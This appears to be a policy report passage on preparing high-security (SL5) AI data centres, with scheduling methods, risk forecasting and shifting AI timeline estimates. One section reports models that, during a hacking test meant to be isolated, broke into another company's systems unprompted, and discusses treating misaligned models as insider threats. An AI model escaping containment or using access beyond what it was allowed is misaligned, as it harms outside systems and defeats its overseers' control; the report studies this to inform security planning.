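A private company cannot investigate its staff as a government can. It can interview references and ask staff to fill in a long disclosure form modelled on the government's, but it can use only sources lawfully open to it. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that this is enough and suggest that governments may have to help, possibly through new legislation. They are also unsure how far companies can monitor staff under privacy law in California, where several leading developers are based. Like securing a facility late, vetting staff late may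 fail because someone who has already worked with the weights or methods may have passed them on.

### What the six months cover

The Task Force aims to give developers the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to let them activate it within six months of deciding to. An earlier goal, on the SL5 Task Force's page *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, was three to six months. Both figures cover only the last stage, when a company that already has a shielded building, suitable chips and vetted staff moves its models in and tightens its rules. A company that had prepared nothing would first need years of construction and procurement.

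Splitting the work this way is sensible because developers could prepare before anyone agrees that SL5 is necessary, and avoid its daily inconvenience until then. But they might treat six months as the whole lead time. The Task Force thinks that, on the current path, developers will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

### Interpretability inside the enclave

The draft standard places interpretability work on the most sensitive models inside weight enclaves, because this work needs direct access to the weights. A researcher who normally looks at a result, changes a few lines of code and tries again would have to get each new version tested and signed. Tools that already work would be less affected, since a developer could approve a tool such as the Jacobian lens as a fixed program. The draft leaves open whether the checks on approved code can accommodate interpretability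 at all.

The secure site therefore affects the safety case at two points. Researchers can develop interpretability methods on weaker models outside the enclave, so that step still doesn't depend on an earlier one. But once a developer activates SL5, researchers can apply those methods to its most capable models only inside the enclave, and any delay in approving their tools delays the evidence for the safety case.

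Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing a model's written reasoning from its answers before they leave the enclave, to save capacity on the outgoing channel. Monitors that read the reasoning would then have to run inside the enclave, as approved software. A developer that planned its site and its monitoring separately might discover this only after building both.

### A national sprint

Sella Nevo, one of the researchers behind RAND's security levels, doubts that companies will build such sites unaided. His *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) proposes that the US government lead a two-to-three-year effort. He argues that companies invest too little in security because they bear only a fraction of the harm when someone compromises their models, and because a company that spends heavily on it falls behind competitors that do not.

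Under his plan, the government would first study whether existing sites are suitable. The Department of Defense or the Department of Energy would then back small pilot sites that could run finished models but not train large ones. Engineers would test the technology there, and staff would learn to work under the restrictions. The government and companies would build full-scale sites only after these pilots, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the full-scale sites and share their operation with companies, much as it does with its national laboratories.

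The pilot would be useful even if the rest ran late, because a developer that discovered a dangerous ability after training could move the model there in an emergency. That would protect the weights from then on, but wouldn't help if they had already been stolen during training. Nevo doesn't make clear whether the two to three years include building the full-scale sites. Those would probably take longer, since he wants a successful pilot first.

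### Progress in 2026

Work is furthest along at the lower end of the security scale. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) breaks SL3 into 262 specific measures, which a company could introduce gradually over six to 12 months. They address 31 kinds of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. The measures would considerably improve protection against criminals and insiders, but they are not meant to stop a determined state.

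RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) also presents a design for SL5 sites that only run trained models, and argues that developers could build them now with proven technology, including devices that physically let data pass in only one direction. The sites would need fixed software, little connectivity and very few people present. Such a site could protect a finished model for an army or an emergency service, but it would suit researchers poorly because they change their software constantly.

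The restrictions seem to make the design feasible. Comer and Young (*Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, 2026) concluded from a design exercise that adding controls to a general-purpose data centre brings limited benefit. They favour a building designed for one purpose, like a factory. If they are right, a developer cannot reach SL5 by improving an ordinary data centre a little each year, and reaching SL3 is less progress towards SL5 than one would expect from the numbering.

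In June, the European standards body ETSI also published security requirements for AI computing platforms, including who can log in and how the system keeps customers who share a chip isolated from each other (Help Net Security, *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*, 2026). In July, the US standards agency, NIST, issued a draft analysis of security gaps in AI data centres, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), and held a workshop at which the SL5 Task Force and RAND presented their standards. These documents make it easier for a company to write security into a contract, but the facilities themselves still have to be built.

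### When capability came first

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems without anyone directing them, starting from a test of their hacking abilities that OpenAI had meant to isolate from the internet. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that the breach involved an unreleased model other than Astra. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) also mentions breaches by models from Anthropic and Meta.

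In this incident, the site failed to contain a model. The same defenses can keep attackers out and a model in, and Thiergart and colleagues treat a misaligned model as a kind of insider threat, although their first draft has no measures specifically for it. An isolated test network is much cheaper than a full SL5 site, so a developer that wants to contain its tests has no reason to wait for shielded rooms or new chips.

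The question of theft arose with Astra only weeks later. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) announced that the company could no longer rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. OpenAI had reached this conclusion the night before, based on tests from the previous few days. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) explains that the company's own safety framework required it to slow development until suitable safeguards were in place.

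About two weeks later, some training and testing of Astra met the requirements, but a "significant number" of tasks were still on hold, according to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) identified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level.

The confirmed result came only 25 days after the first public warning. RAND allows at least six months for SL3, and the Task Force allows up to six months to activate SL5 at a company that has already prepared. A developer that waits for its tests to show a dangerous ability will therefore have time to restrict access, move some work and stop the rest, but not to build secure facilities.

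OpenAI's pause was a good sign. Mint's *OpenAI pauses some work on new AI model over cybersecurity concerns* calls it one of the first times an AI developer publicly held back a model over security. OpenAI followed its own rule on the order of steps, though no law required it to, and accepted some delay. But the weights already existed when the requirements became stricter, so the pause could not protect them from an earlier theft. There is no public evidence of one. OpenAI was also rewriting its safety framework at the time, so the rule may change.

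### What strict security costs

Some safety researchers worry that strict security would slow their own work and shut out the people who check it, and the SL5 draft gives them reason to. Interpretability researchers would wait for code approvals, outside evaluators would need clearance or an escort, and dividing knowledge among staff would leave fewer employees able to notice and report problems. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues expect the highest levels of protection for research methods to restrict remote work, travel and communication.

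The objection is stronger against guarding methods than against guarding weights. A developer can protect weights largely by controlling machines and one narrow channel, and outside reviewers can still submit tests and receive results. To protect methods from a capable state, it has to control what researchers tell one another, including what safety researchers tell colleagues at other companies. A developer could reasonably secure its weights first and continue to publish safety work, accepting that some methods will leak. The planner also needs to clear outside reviewers early, or the safety case will still be unreviewed when everything else is ready.

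Others argue that high security is wasted if rivals are close behind. A competitor that will build an equally capable model in three months gains at most three months by stealing one. If a company then releases an equally capable model for anyone to download, nobody gains anything by theft. This is a good argument against spending tens of billions of dollars to keep a small lead over a strong rival.

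This argument is less persuasive about other thieves. Criminal groups and smaller states may be years from training such a model themselves, and measures well below SL5 would stop many of them. A rival's progress also doesn't reduce the danger from sabotaged training data or from a model that escapes during testing. And a developer that plans to use a short lead for a safety pause would lose that time if a rival stole its latest model.

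The Carnegie Endowment (2026) estimates that opening a year late would cost an illustrative 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million over its lifetime. If the cost is proportional to the delay, a three-month delay to add a security feature would cost about $125 million. Companies therefore have a strong reason to choose a secure design before construction starts, when it may add little or no delay.

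### Two to four years

The published estimates cover quite different degrees of protection.

| Measure | Published timing | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| SL3 | Six to 12 months (RAND) | Does not stop determined states |
| SL5 site for running finished models | Developers can start building now (RAND) | Fixed software, so little research |
| National sprint towards SL5 | Two to three years (Nevo) | May not include full-scale sites |
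| SL5 for training and research | Option by 2028 or 2029 (Thiergart and colleagues) | Up to six more months to activate |

A site that protects frontier research from the most capable states would probably take two to four years to prepare from the start of a serious effort, and the upper end is more likely. The Task Force's dates are goals rather than forecasts, and they assume that companies start preparing now.

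The slowest step is probably designing and manufacturing chips with the missing security features, which takes years and depends on a few suppliers. A developer that did without those features would next have to wait for the building and its electricity. IFP's *Special Compute Zones* notes that the world's largest maker of gas turbines is reportedly sold out beyond 2030. Ordinary data centres face the same queue, so a developer could save time by building the secure site where it has already arranged power.

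The dependency is soft, since developers can do sensitive research at sites that fall short of SL5, and all of them do so today. But a planner who overrides it cannot make up for it later, as one could by recounting chips or repeating a rushed safety review. For models whose theft would do little lasting harm, SL3 and a properly isolated test network are a sensible minimum. For a model that could automate AI research, the planner should treat the dependency as hard and have the secure site working before training starts.

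## Estimating durations and finding the critical path

A planner who wants the secure site working before training starts has to know how soon the site could be ready and whether another chain would take longer. The planner can work out both from the nine-step network once each step has a duration. This section uses illustrative round numbers, in months, because published estimates for the three chains run from several months to five years, too wide a range to reduce to single figures.

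### A pass forwards and a pass backwards

The planner first works forwards from the start of the plan to find the earliest date for each step:

- earliest start = the latest of the predecessors' earliest finishes (0 if there are none)
- earliest finish = earliest start + duration

For example, technicians can install the verification devices only after the joint tests end, at month 27, and both governments sign the agreement, at month 30. Installation therefore starts at month 30 and ends at month 42. The earliest the whole plan can end is the largest earliest finish of any step.

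The planner then works backwards from that end to find how late each step could run without moving it:

- latest finish = the earliest of the successors' latest starts (the end of the plan if there are none)
- latest start = latest finish − duration
- slack = latest start − earliest start

A step has to finish in time for whichever of its successors must start first. The joint tests and the negotiations both depend on the devices. The tests could start as late as month 24 without delaying the plan, but the negotiations have to start by month 21, so the devices have to be ready by then, three months after their earliest finish.

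| Step | Duration | Earliest start | Earliest finish | Latest start | Latest finish | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Develop verification devices | 18 | 0 | 18 | 3 | 21 | 3 |
| Test the devices jointly | 9 | 18 | 27 | 24 | 33 | 6 |
| Negotiate the agreement | 12 | 18 | 30 | 21 | 33 | 3 |
| Install the devices | 12 | 30 | 42 | 33 | 45 | 3 |
| Design and order the secure site | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 | 12 | 0 |
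| Build and accredit the site | 24 | 12 | 36 | 12 | 36 | 0 |
| Move sensitive research in | 3 | 36 | 39 | 36 | 39 | 0 |
| Develop interpretability methods | 24 | 0 | 24 | 15 | 39 | 15 |
| Write and review the safety case | 6 | 39 | 45 | 39 | 45 | 0 |

The plan ends at month 45. The critical path starts with designing the secure site, continues through building it and moving the research in, and ends with the safety case. The verification chain ends at month 42, so it has three months of slack, and interpretability has 15.

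Steps on the same chain share their slack. The last column of the table shows three months each for developing the devices, negotiating and installing, but these are the same three months. If the engineers finish the devices at month 21, the diplomats and technicians have no slack left, and the joint tests have three months of slack instead of six.

GAO's *The Forward and Backward Pass* does the same calculation for the last jobs on a new house, such as setting the meters and testing the plumbing. Its formulas add or subtract one day at each step, because they count whole working days and a one-day job starts and ends on the same date. A plan that counts elapsed months from zero doesn't need this correction. GAO's *Early and Late Dates*, which calls slack "total float", says a scheduler should ideally enter only the programme's start date by hand and calculate all the others.

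### The step that sets the date

Interpretability is the hardest of the three starting steps, but in this network its researchers could start more than a year late without delaying the final decision, while signing a building contract late would delay it immediately. That might surprise someone who had followed only the arguments about alignment, because people argue most about steps that are uncertain or controversial, and such steps need not lie on the longest chain. GAO objects to tracking only hand-picked activities for the same reason.

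The critical path depends on the estimated durations, so the network is not evidence that secure facilities are the real bottleneck. Interpretability would become critical if it took more than 39 months, and the verification chain would if it overran by more than three months. The published estimates are consistent with either the verification chain or the secure site taking longer. The calculation does show how large an error would change the answer, and three months is a small error in a plan of nearly four years.

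### Ranges instead of single figures

A single figure of 24 months for building the site leaves out how sure anybody is of it. The developers of PERT, the US Navy's version of the method, asked for three figures: an optimistic duration (*o*), the most likely one (*m*) and a pessimistic one (*p*). Snyder and colleagues give the usual approximations for combining them:

- mean = (*o* + 4*m* + *p*) / 6
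- standard deviation = (*p* − *o*) / 6

Suppose the builders estimate 18 months at the shortest, 24 most likely and 48 at the longest. The mean is (18 + 96 + 48) / 6 = 27 months, and the standard deviation, a measure of spread, is (48 − 18) / 6 = 5 months. The mean is higher than the most likely figure because the builders can save at most six months but could lose 24. With 27 months instead of 24, the plan ends at month 48.

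The two formulas come from the beta distribution, a curve with a single peak and fixed ends. Snyder and colleagues see no theoretical reason to prefer this curve to others, and use it because it is simple and suits the calculations. On the curve for these three figures, the builders have only about one chance in three of finishing within 24 months, the most likely duration.

A planner can estimate how long a whole chain will take by adding its steps' means and variances (the squares of the standard deviations). In an example from Snyder and colleagues, the critical path has a mean of 35 months and a standard deviation of 3.24 months, which gives about an 82 per cent chance of finishing within 38 months. This shortcut works only if delays on different steps are independent and no other chain ends up longer than the planned critical path. The second condition often fails when several chains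 are nearly as long as the critical path.

### Where chains meet

A step that waits for several chains starts when the slowest of them ends. Suppose three independent chains each end at month 40 if they run on time and at month 50 if they run late, with equal odds. Each chain ends at month 45 on average, but all three are on time in only one case in eight (0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5). In the other seven cases the next step starts at month 50, so its average start is month 48.75, almost four months after the average end of any one chain.

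Schedulers call this effect merge bias. GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation* describes a US Coast Guard ship whose delivery milestone was already five days behind schedule and still had 57 chains of work leading into it. The programme's managers had identified only one risk for the 3,920 remaining activities. Even if each chain had a 99 per cent chance of finishing on time (an illustrative figure), the chance of all 57 doing so would be only about 56 per cent.

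Snyder and colleagues measured the effect by arranging 128 identical tasks in different numbers of parallel chains. More chains shortened the project, but by less than the number of chains would suggest. A task that finishes early can make up for a late one on the same chain, but not on another. They also simulated 500 networks with a more realistic structure and found that those with one dominant longest path were much more likely to finish on time than those with several paths of similar length. They caution that every task in these networks had the same range of durations, unlike real tasks. The nine-step network is probably the riskier kind, because its second chain is only three months shorter than its first.

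Chains are rarely independent, though. In GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Risk Drivers*, one cause, such as labour productivity, changes the length of many activities at once. In a transition plan, a diplomatic crisis could delay both the joint tests and the negotiations. As with the conditions in Google's plan, shared causes raise the chance that everything goes well. For the three chains above, that chance rises from one in eight to at most one in two. Shared causes also make very long delays more likely, because the steps along a chain then tend to run late together instead of offsetting one another.

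### Simulating the plan

Once many steps are uncertain, adding up averages no longer works well, and planners usually simulate the schedule instead:

1. Give every step a range of durations.
2. Let a computer draw one duration for each step at random from its range.
3. Run the forward pass with those durations, and record the end date and the longest chain.
4. Repeat this thousands of times, and count how often the plan ended by each date.

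GAO's *Schedule Risk Analysis with Three-Point Duration Estimates* simulates the schedule for building a house. The ordinary calculation gave 10 February as the finish date. In the simulation, the builders had about a 7 per cent chance of finishing by then, and the expected date was 25 February. A contractor who wanted to be 70 per cent certain of finishing on time would have to promise 2 March.

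The same runs show how often each step lies on the longest chain, which Snyder and colleagues call the step's criticality. If only the construction time of the secure site varied, along the curve described above, and the other eight steps took as long as in the table, the builders would finish in less than 21 months in about 12 per cent of the runs. In those runs, the verification chain would determine the finish date, although a planner using only the table would call its steps non-critical. In a real plan all the steps vary, so the share of runs in which the verification steps are critical could be much higher.

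A test that may fail needs different treatment because it usually causes either no delay or a long one. In GAO's *Probabilistic Branching*, the new owner of the house has a 30 per cent chance of getting into a dispute with the contractor that adds 40 working days. The distribution of finish dates then has two separate humps. The joint tests in the nine-step network could work the same way. Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that one side's engineers fool the devices, and that the developers then need six months to redesign them and nine to test them again. The plan would end at month 45 if the first tests succeeded and at month 54 if they failed, so it would never end at the average, which is a little under month 48.

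Simulated dates are not always better than official ones. GAO's *Conducting a Schedule Risk Analysis* describes a hospital project in Las Vegas that had to finish by 29 August 2011. The auditors interviewed 14 experts, simulated 20 risks and estimated a realistic finish between 1 March and 17 May 2012. The government accepted the building on 14 December 2011, three and a half months after the official date and two and a half months before the start of the auditors' range. In their simulation, the chance of finishing by then was only 5 to 10 per cent. One case is not enough to show whether the method was too pessimistic, especially as GAO describes such results as the dates to expect if managers do nothing more about the risks.

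### Getting honest estimates

A simulation's results depend on the accuracy of the ranges that people supply. Snyder and colleagues note that some workers give short estimates to avoid having their task identified as the one holding up the project, while others give long ones to get more resources. GAO's *Collecting Anonymous and Unbiased Risk Data* recommends interviewing experts anonymously and without a senior person in the room, since people whose worst case is worse than management's may fear punishment or exclusion from the team. For example, an engineer who thinks a secure site will take five years may not say so in front of an executive who has promised it in two. GAO also recommends interviewing junior staff, who know the daily work.

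A range is better than a single figure, but it does not show why the duration might vary. GAO gives the example of a construction manager who estimates that a drywall job will take six days at worst. The manager may be thinking of missing materials, bad weather, slow workers, late design changes or all of these. A planner should therefore ask what would cause the worst case, and note any cause that would also affect other steps.

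GAO also warns against shortening an estimate just because someone wants an earlier finish. Planners of an AI transition are especially tempted to do this, because they cannot move the deadline and the durations are the easiest numbers in the plan to change.

The other main remedy is reference-class forecasting, which bases estimates on how similar projects turned out. In the method described by *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, a study by the consultancy Oxford Global Projects, the forecaster collects past projects of the same kind, finds out how much they overran, and adds the corresponding margin to the new estimate. *Survival of the Unfittest* (2013) explains that this moves the best guess towards the average of past projects and widens the range of plausible outcomes to match theirs. Forecasters seem to use the method rarely. *From Nobel Prize to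 Project Management* (2013) mentions a review of several hundred forecasts, none of which used it.

In the nuclear study (2019), half of 200 nuclear projects overran their schedules by 40 per cent or less, and 80 per cent overran by 104 per cent or less. If the secure site were like these projects, its 24-month build would need about 34 months for an even chance of finishing on time and about 49 for an 80 per cent chance. With the other steps unchanged, the plan would end around month 55 for the first estimate and month 70 for the second. The builders' pessimistic figure of 48 months would be too short in roughly one case in five.

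A data centre is not a nuclear plant, and the group that commissioned the study had already called for larger safety margins. But underground mines in the same study had a median overrun of 50 per cent, so long delays are not limited to nuclear work. According to the study, a forecaster who claims that a project is less risky than its predecessors should have hard evidence, since otherwise optimism returns to the forecast.

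The choice of comparison matters more for cost. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares final costs with the budgets when the decision to build was made, for 11,011 projects in 126 countries. A secure site for AI research has something in common with several of the paper's project categories.

| Type of project | Average cost overrun | Projects more than 50 per cent over budget |
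|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 1% | 2% |
| Defence | 52% | 20% |
| Buildings | 58% | 28% |
| IT | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 120% | 55% |
| Nuclear waste storage | 233% | 52% |

IT projects go over budget by more on average than buildings do, although fewer of them go badly over. A small number of disasters must account for much of the IT average, so a planner who has seen ten IT projects go reasonably well still knows little about how the next one will go. Flyvbjerg and colleagues attribute solar power's good record to repetition, because a solar farm consists of many copies of one standard unit. If they are right, builders could schedule a secure site made of identical shielded modules more reliably than a one-off design. However, they compared broad groups of project types, which is a fairly rough test of that explanation.

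Cost overruns are only a loose guide to delays. The two had a correlation of 0.39 in the nuclear data, but a project can run over budget and still finish on time. The organisers of the Olympic Games can change neither the date nor the scope, and *The Oxford Olympics Study 2024* (2024) suggests that this may be why their costs overrun so much. Extra money can often get a late stadium finished on time, but it is less reliable for speeding up a late scientific discovery.

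### Building and discovering

Reference classes work best for things people already know how to build. *Policy and Planning for Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) recommends them especially for projects that are new to the place but use familiar technology, such as a city's first subway. The walls, doors and power supply of a secure site fit that description, but the automatic checks on incoming code are still an unsolved problem. A planner can split such a step in two, using past projects to estimate the construction and treating the unsolved part separately.

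No comparable record exists for the unsolved part. Engineers who estimate the cost of fusion power plants have a similar difficulty. According to *Extension of the fusion power plant costing standard* (2026), their central problem with reference classes is that no fleet of fusion plants exists, so they have turned to the record of other very large projects. That record may give a fair idea of how construction goes wrong once a design works, but it is much less useful for estimating how long it will take to arrive at a working design. The nuclear study has the same limitation because it covered only finished or nearly finished projects, and abandoned ones have no final duration to measure.

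Research may also have no worst-case duration. The three-point formula needs a pessimistic estimate, and a planner can defend 48 months for the site, but nobody can defend such a limit for learning to read a model's aims or for persuading two hostile governments to sign. If the planner enters 48 months anyway, the resulting mean depends on an invented number.

Some quantities have no meaningful average. *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) lists the largest cost overruns of IT projects among the data that may follow distributions with an infinite mean. In such a distribution, the average of past cases keeps rising as more cases are added, because eventually one appears that outweighs all the others. If the time needed to solve research problems follows such a distribution, a longer record of past research would not make the average more reliable.

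### Steps that may never succeed

The forward pass assumes that every step will finish. Suppose, for illustration, that there is a 20 per cent chance that interpretability methods never become good enough, and that if they do, success is equally likely in each of the first 48 months. The average time to success is then 24 months, as in the table, but only among the cases that succeed. Over all cases there is no finite average, because in one out of five the step never ends.

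In the table, interpretability can take until month 39 before it delays the plan. Under these assumptions, the researchers would succeed by then in 65 per cent of cases (0.8 × 39 / 48). Even with 15 months of slack, there is about one chance in three that the safety case could not start on time. If interpretability were the only uncertainty, the plan would still finish at month 45 in 65 per cent of cases and would never finish in 20 per cent.

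If the researchers have not succeeded after 24 months, the chance that they never will has risen from 20 to 33 per cent, because half of the possible successes would have come by then. After 36 months without success, it is 50 per cent. When an ordinary step runs late, each month of work still brings it closer to completion, so a scheduler moves the finish date back. A long delay in a research step may be evidence that the method does not work, and repeatedly moving the date back would conceal this.

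Planners can partly represent this in a simulation by letting some runs fail for good. The simulation then gives a chance of finishing by each date, which here never exceeds 80 per cent however much time is allowed. Planners still have to estimate the chance of failure themselves, because neither the network nor any record of past projects contains it. For a step like interpretability, the table should therefore give both the chance that it ever succeeds and the time it would take if it does.

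## What fails when the deadline moves closer

With its illustrative durations, the nine-step network ends at month 45 at the earliest, and capable AI may arrive before then. A planner can try several deadlines on the same network to see what would be lost with less time.

### The network at 60, 36 and 24 months

To test a deadline, the planner subtracts the plan's end month from it and adds the result to each step's slack. With a 36-month deadline, the result is 36 − 45 = −9. Building the secure site had no slack, so it now has minus nine months, and the slack on interpretability falls from 15 months to six.

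| | Ends at month | Deadline 60 | Deadline 36 | Deadline 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Secure site, then safety case | 45 | 15 months early | 9 months late | 21 months late |
| Verification devices, then agreement | 42 | 18 months early | 6 months late | 18 months late |
| Interpretability, then safety case, if the case did not wait for the site | 30 | 30 months early | 6 months early | 6 months late |
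| Steps finished | | 9 of 9 | 6 of 9 | 3 of 9 |

With a 60-month deadline, the whole plan fits with 15 months to spare. With a 36-month deadline, the teams have finished six steps when time runs out. The devices work and have passed their joint tests, both governments have signed, an outside authority has just approved the site, and reviewers can find planted aims in a model. But nobody can check compliance with the agreement, because technicians are only halfway through installing the devices. The research is still in the old offices, and there is no safety case.

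At 24 months, only the devices, the site's design and the interpretability methods are finished. The negotiations and the site's construction are halfway done, and all three chains are late.

A progress report would make both situations look better than they are. The nine steps take 120 months of work in total, of which the teams have done 105 months (87.5 per cent) by month 36 and 78 months (65 per cent) by month 24. But only the last three steps protect anything once finished: installing the devices, moving the research in and reviewing the safety case. They take 21 months of work. The other 99 months produce things those steps need, such as a signed treaty or an empty building.

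Protection arrives in jumps near the end of the plan, so a shorter deadline does not reduce it in proportion. Shortening the deadline from 60 months to 45 removes no safeguards, but shortening it to 36 removes all of them.

### A safety case that waits for a building

One late step can hold up a safeguard whose other parts are ready. With a deadline of 36 months, the interpretability methods are finished a year early, and reviewers could use them to write and approve a safety case by month 30. But they have to wait, because the case assumes that nobody has stolen the weights, and the research does not move into the secure site until month 39.

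Each month the builders saved would bring the case forward by a month, until the site was ready as early as the methods. Before that point, faster progress in interpretability would not help.

The developer could ignore the order and have the case approved at month 30, since the dependency is soft. If a thief then copied the weights in month 33, the approval would formally remain in force, and staff might go on relying on it. An approved case with a false assumption can give the developer confidence to build the next system, whereas everyone can at least see when a safety case is missing.

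Developers may soon face this choice. In its August 2026 forecast, the AI Futures Project judged that Anthropic and OpenAI were not yet secure against current AI agents, so it did not credit them with SL3, although it thought they might do better on the security of weights alone. In November the group warned that if a company soon trained an AI able to replace its researchers, China could probably steal the training recipe and perhaps the weights.

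### Chips that two safeguards need

The nine-step network leaves out chips, although the secure site and the agreement may both depend on them. Thiergart and colleagues want the chips in an SL5 site to have five security features, four of which resemble those in verification proposals.

| Chip feature | Use in a secure site | Use in checking an agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Its own identity and secret keys | Shows that a chip is genuine before it receives any weights | Lets inspectors recognise the chip and estimate where it is |
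| Proof of which code is running | Keeps unapproved code away from the weights | Shows inspectors whether the declared work is the real work |
| Memory that the host computer cannot read | Protects the weights if an intruder takes over the host | Lets an outsider check the code without seeing the data |
| Resistance to physical tampering | Stops a thief who can touch the chip | Stops the owner from altering the chip to send false reports |

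The remaining feature, encrypted links between chips, has no obvious counterpart. It could even interfere with network taps, because a tap on an encrypted cable would record scrambled data that the laboratory would later have to reproduce exactly.

The comparison suggests that a delay in designing such chips would hold up both safeguards, though this is an inference from two sets of requirements that different groups wrote for different purposes. Suppose, for illustration, that the chips arrive at month 40, and that both the site's approval and the installation of the devices have to wait for them. The research then moves in by month 43, and reviewers accept the safety case at month 49, four months later than in the original network. Technicians finish installing the devices at month 52, ten months later. The original network would have met a 48-month deadline, but this single delay makes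 the plan miss it for both the safety case and the agreement.

Chips that secure a site and chips that verify an international agreement must guard against different opponents. The owner of a secure site wants chips that run only the code it has approved. Under an agreement, the owner is the suspect, so a chip that runs whatever the owner approves would prove little to a foreign government. Chip makers would have to settle who controls the keys before one design could serve both purposes.

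Inspectors enforcing the agreement can also rely on taps and other devices outside the chips, so a delay would probably hurt the secure site more than the agreement. But the mutually verified data centre that Harack and colleagues propose might need similar chips, even if ordinary data centres did not.

The two efforts already share some people. The SL5 draft acknowledges a contribution from the chief executive of the verification startup Lucid Computing. Chip-security experts who work on one safeguard are unavailable for the other, which could delay both even if the designs turn out to have little in common.

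### One date for every safeguard

Safeguards that share no steps, staff or suppliers can still fail together, because the arrival of capable AI sets the deadline for all of them. If it comes early, diplomats, builders and interpretability researchers all have less time to finish.

Let T be the time at which capable AI arrives, and let p<sub>1</sub>(t), p<sub>2</sub>(t) and p<sub>3</sub>(t) be the chances that each of three safeguards is ready by time t. If the work on each safeguard goes well or badly independently of the others, then:

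P(all three missing) = Σ<sub>t</sub> P(T = t) × (1 − p<sub>1</sub>(t)) × (1 − p<sub>2</sub>(t)) × (1 − p<sub>3</sub>(t))

In words, the planner works out the chance of total failure separately for each possible date, and then averages over the dates.

Suppose capable AI arrives in either two years or eight, with equal odds. Each of three safeguards has a 10 per cent chance of being ready in two years and a 90 per cent chance of being ready in eight. Taken alone, each looks 50 per cent likely to be ready in time. A planner who treated the three as independent would put the chance that all of them are missing at 12.5 per cent (0.5 cubed).

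The correct figure is 0.5 × 0.9<sup>3</sup> + 0.5 × 0.1<sup>3</sup>, or 36.5 per cent, which is almost three times 12.5 per cent. Nearly all of it comes from the two-year case. The whole difference arises because the planner does not know the date. If the planner knew the date, and each safeguard had a 50 per cent chance of being ready by then, 12.5 per cent would be right.

Because the safeguards share a deadline, their failures are also correlated. If a developer finds at the deadline that one safeguard is missing, the chance that another is missing rises from 50 to 82 per cent, because the first failure is evidence that the deadline came early.

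Adding more safeguards helps less than one would expect. With ten safeguards like these, simple multiplication gives a chance of about 0.1 per cent that all ten are missing, but the correct figure is over 17 per cent. If the deadline comes in two years, ten slow projects would help little more than three. Improving their chances of being ready in eight years would barely change the chance that all are missing. Raising a single safeguard's chance of being ready in two years from 10 to 30 per cent would lower the chance that all three are missing from 36.5 to about 28 per cent.

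In the example, the chance that all three safeguards are ready is also 36.5 per cent, instead of 12.5. The shared deadline therefore improves the odds of a plan that needs all three, but it makes the safeguards much worse as backups for one another. Plan A relies on them in both ways. It needs the agreement to gain time for alignment research, and it keeps expert-level AIs in guarded data centres in case that research has not yet succeeded.

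### Forecasts that keep moving

The real date is about as uncertain as the one in the example, and even careful forecasters have changed their estimates by years within months. The AI Futures Project is an especially clear case because it publishes the reasons for its revisions.

The AI Futures Project's main milestone used to be the automated coder, reached when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. The group's *AI Futures Model* (December 2025) placed the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had, in large part because the group now expected AI to speed up research less before that point.

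Three months later the estimates reversed direction and moved earlier. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reports that the median forecast of Daniel Kokotajlo, the group's director, moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. A median is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his forecast from early 2032 to mid-2030, according to AI Productivity's *AI Timeline Forecasters Just Moved Their Predictions 1.5 Years Closer* (2026).

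In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved their estimates slightly earlier, with somewhat more confidence. They extrapolated from three measures, which all gave similar dates: how much AI speeds up programmers, a leading developer's revenue, and how long a task AI can complete. However, they chose many of the inputs themselves and conceded that they might have unknowingly favoured their existing views. Halstead gave the automated coder a 60 per cent chance of arriving by January 2030 and an 80 per cent chance by January 2035. These forecasts assume that companies go as fast as the technology allows.

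The confidence lasted less than three months, until 5 November, when METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reported that AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to the Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, benchmark scores of Anthropic's models had grown about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and it attributed most of the acceleration to AI.

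Five days later, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) estimated that AI alone had sped up progress to 1.7 times its historical rate. In August, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4 per cent chance of reaching that speed by November. All of them now expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027, unless companies deliberately slow down a good deal. Lifland's median had been about 2030. A superhuman AI researcher here means, roughly, an AI that a company would rather have alone than the world's best human researchers without any AI.

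The forecasters tried several extrapolations, and most gave a date between early 2027 and mid-2028. But most rely on METR's estimate or on figures from Anthropic, including staff members' opinions of their own productivity, so the agreement between the extrapolations is weaker evidence than it looks. The forecasters also could not firmly explain why their earlier model had been wrong.

METR's evidence is hard for outsiders to judge. Four of its researchers spent 11 weeks at Anthropic, but METR says the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations. The report also covers only one company.

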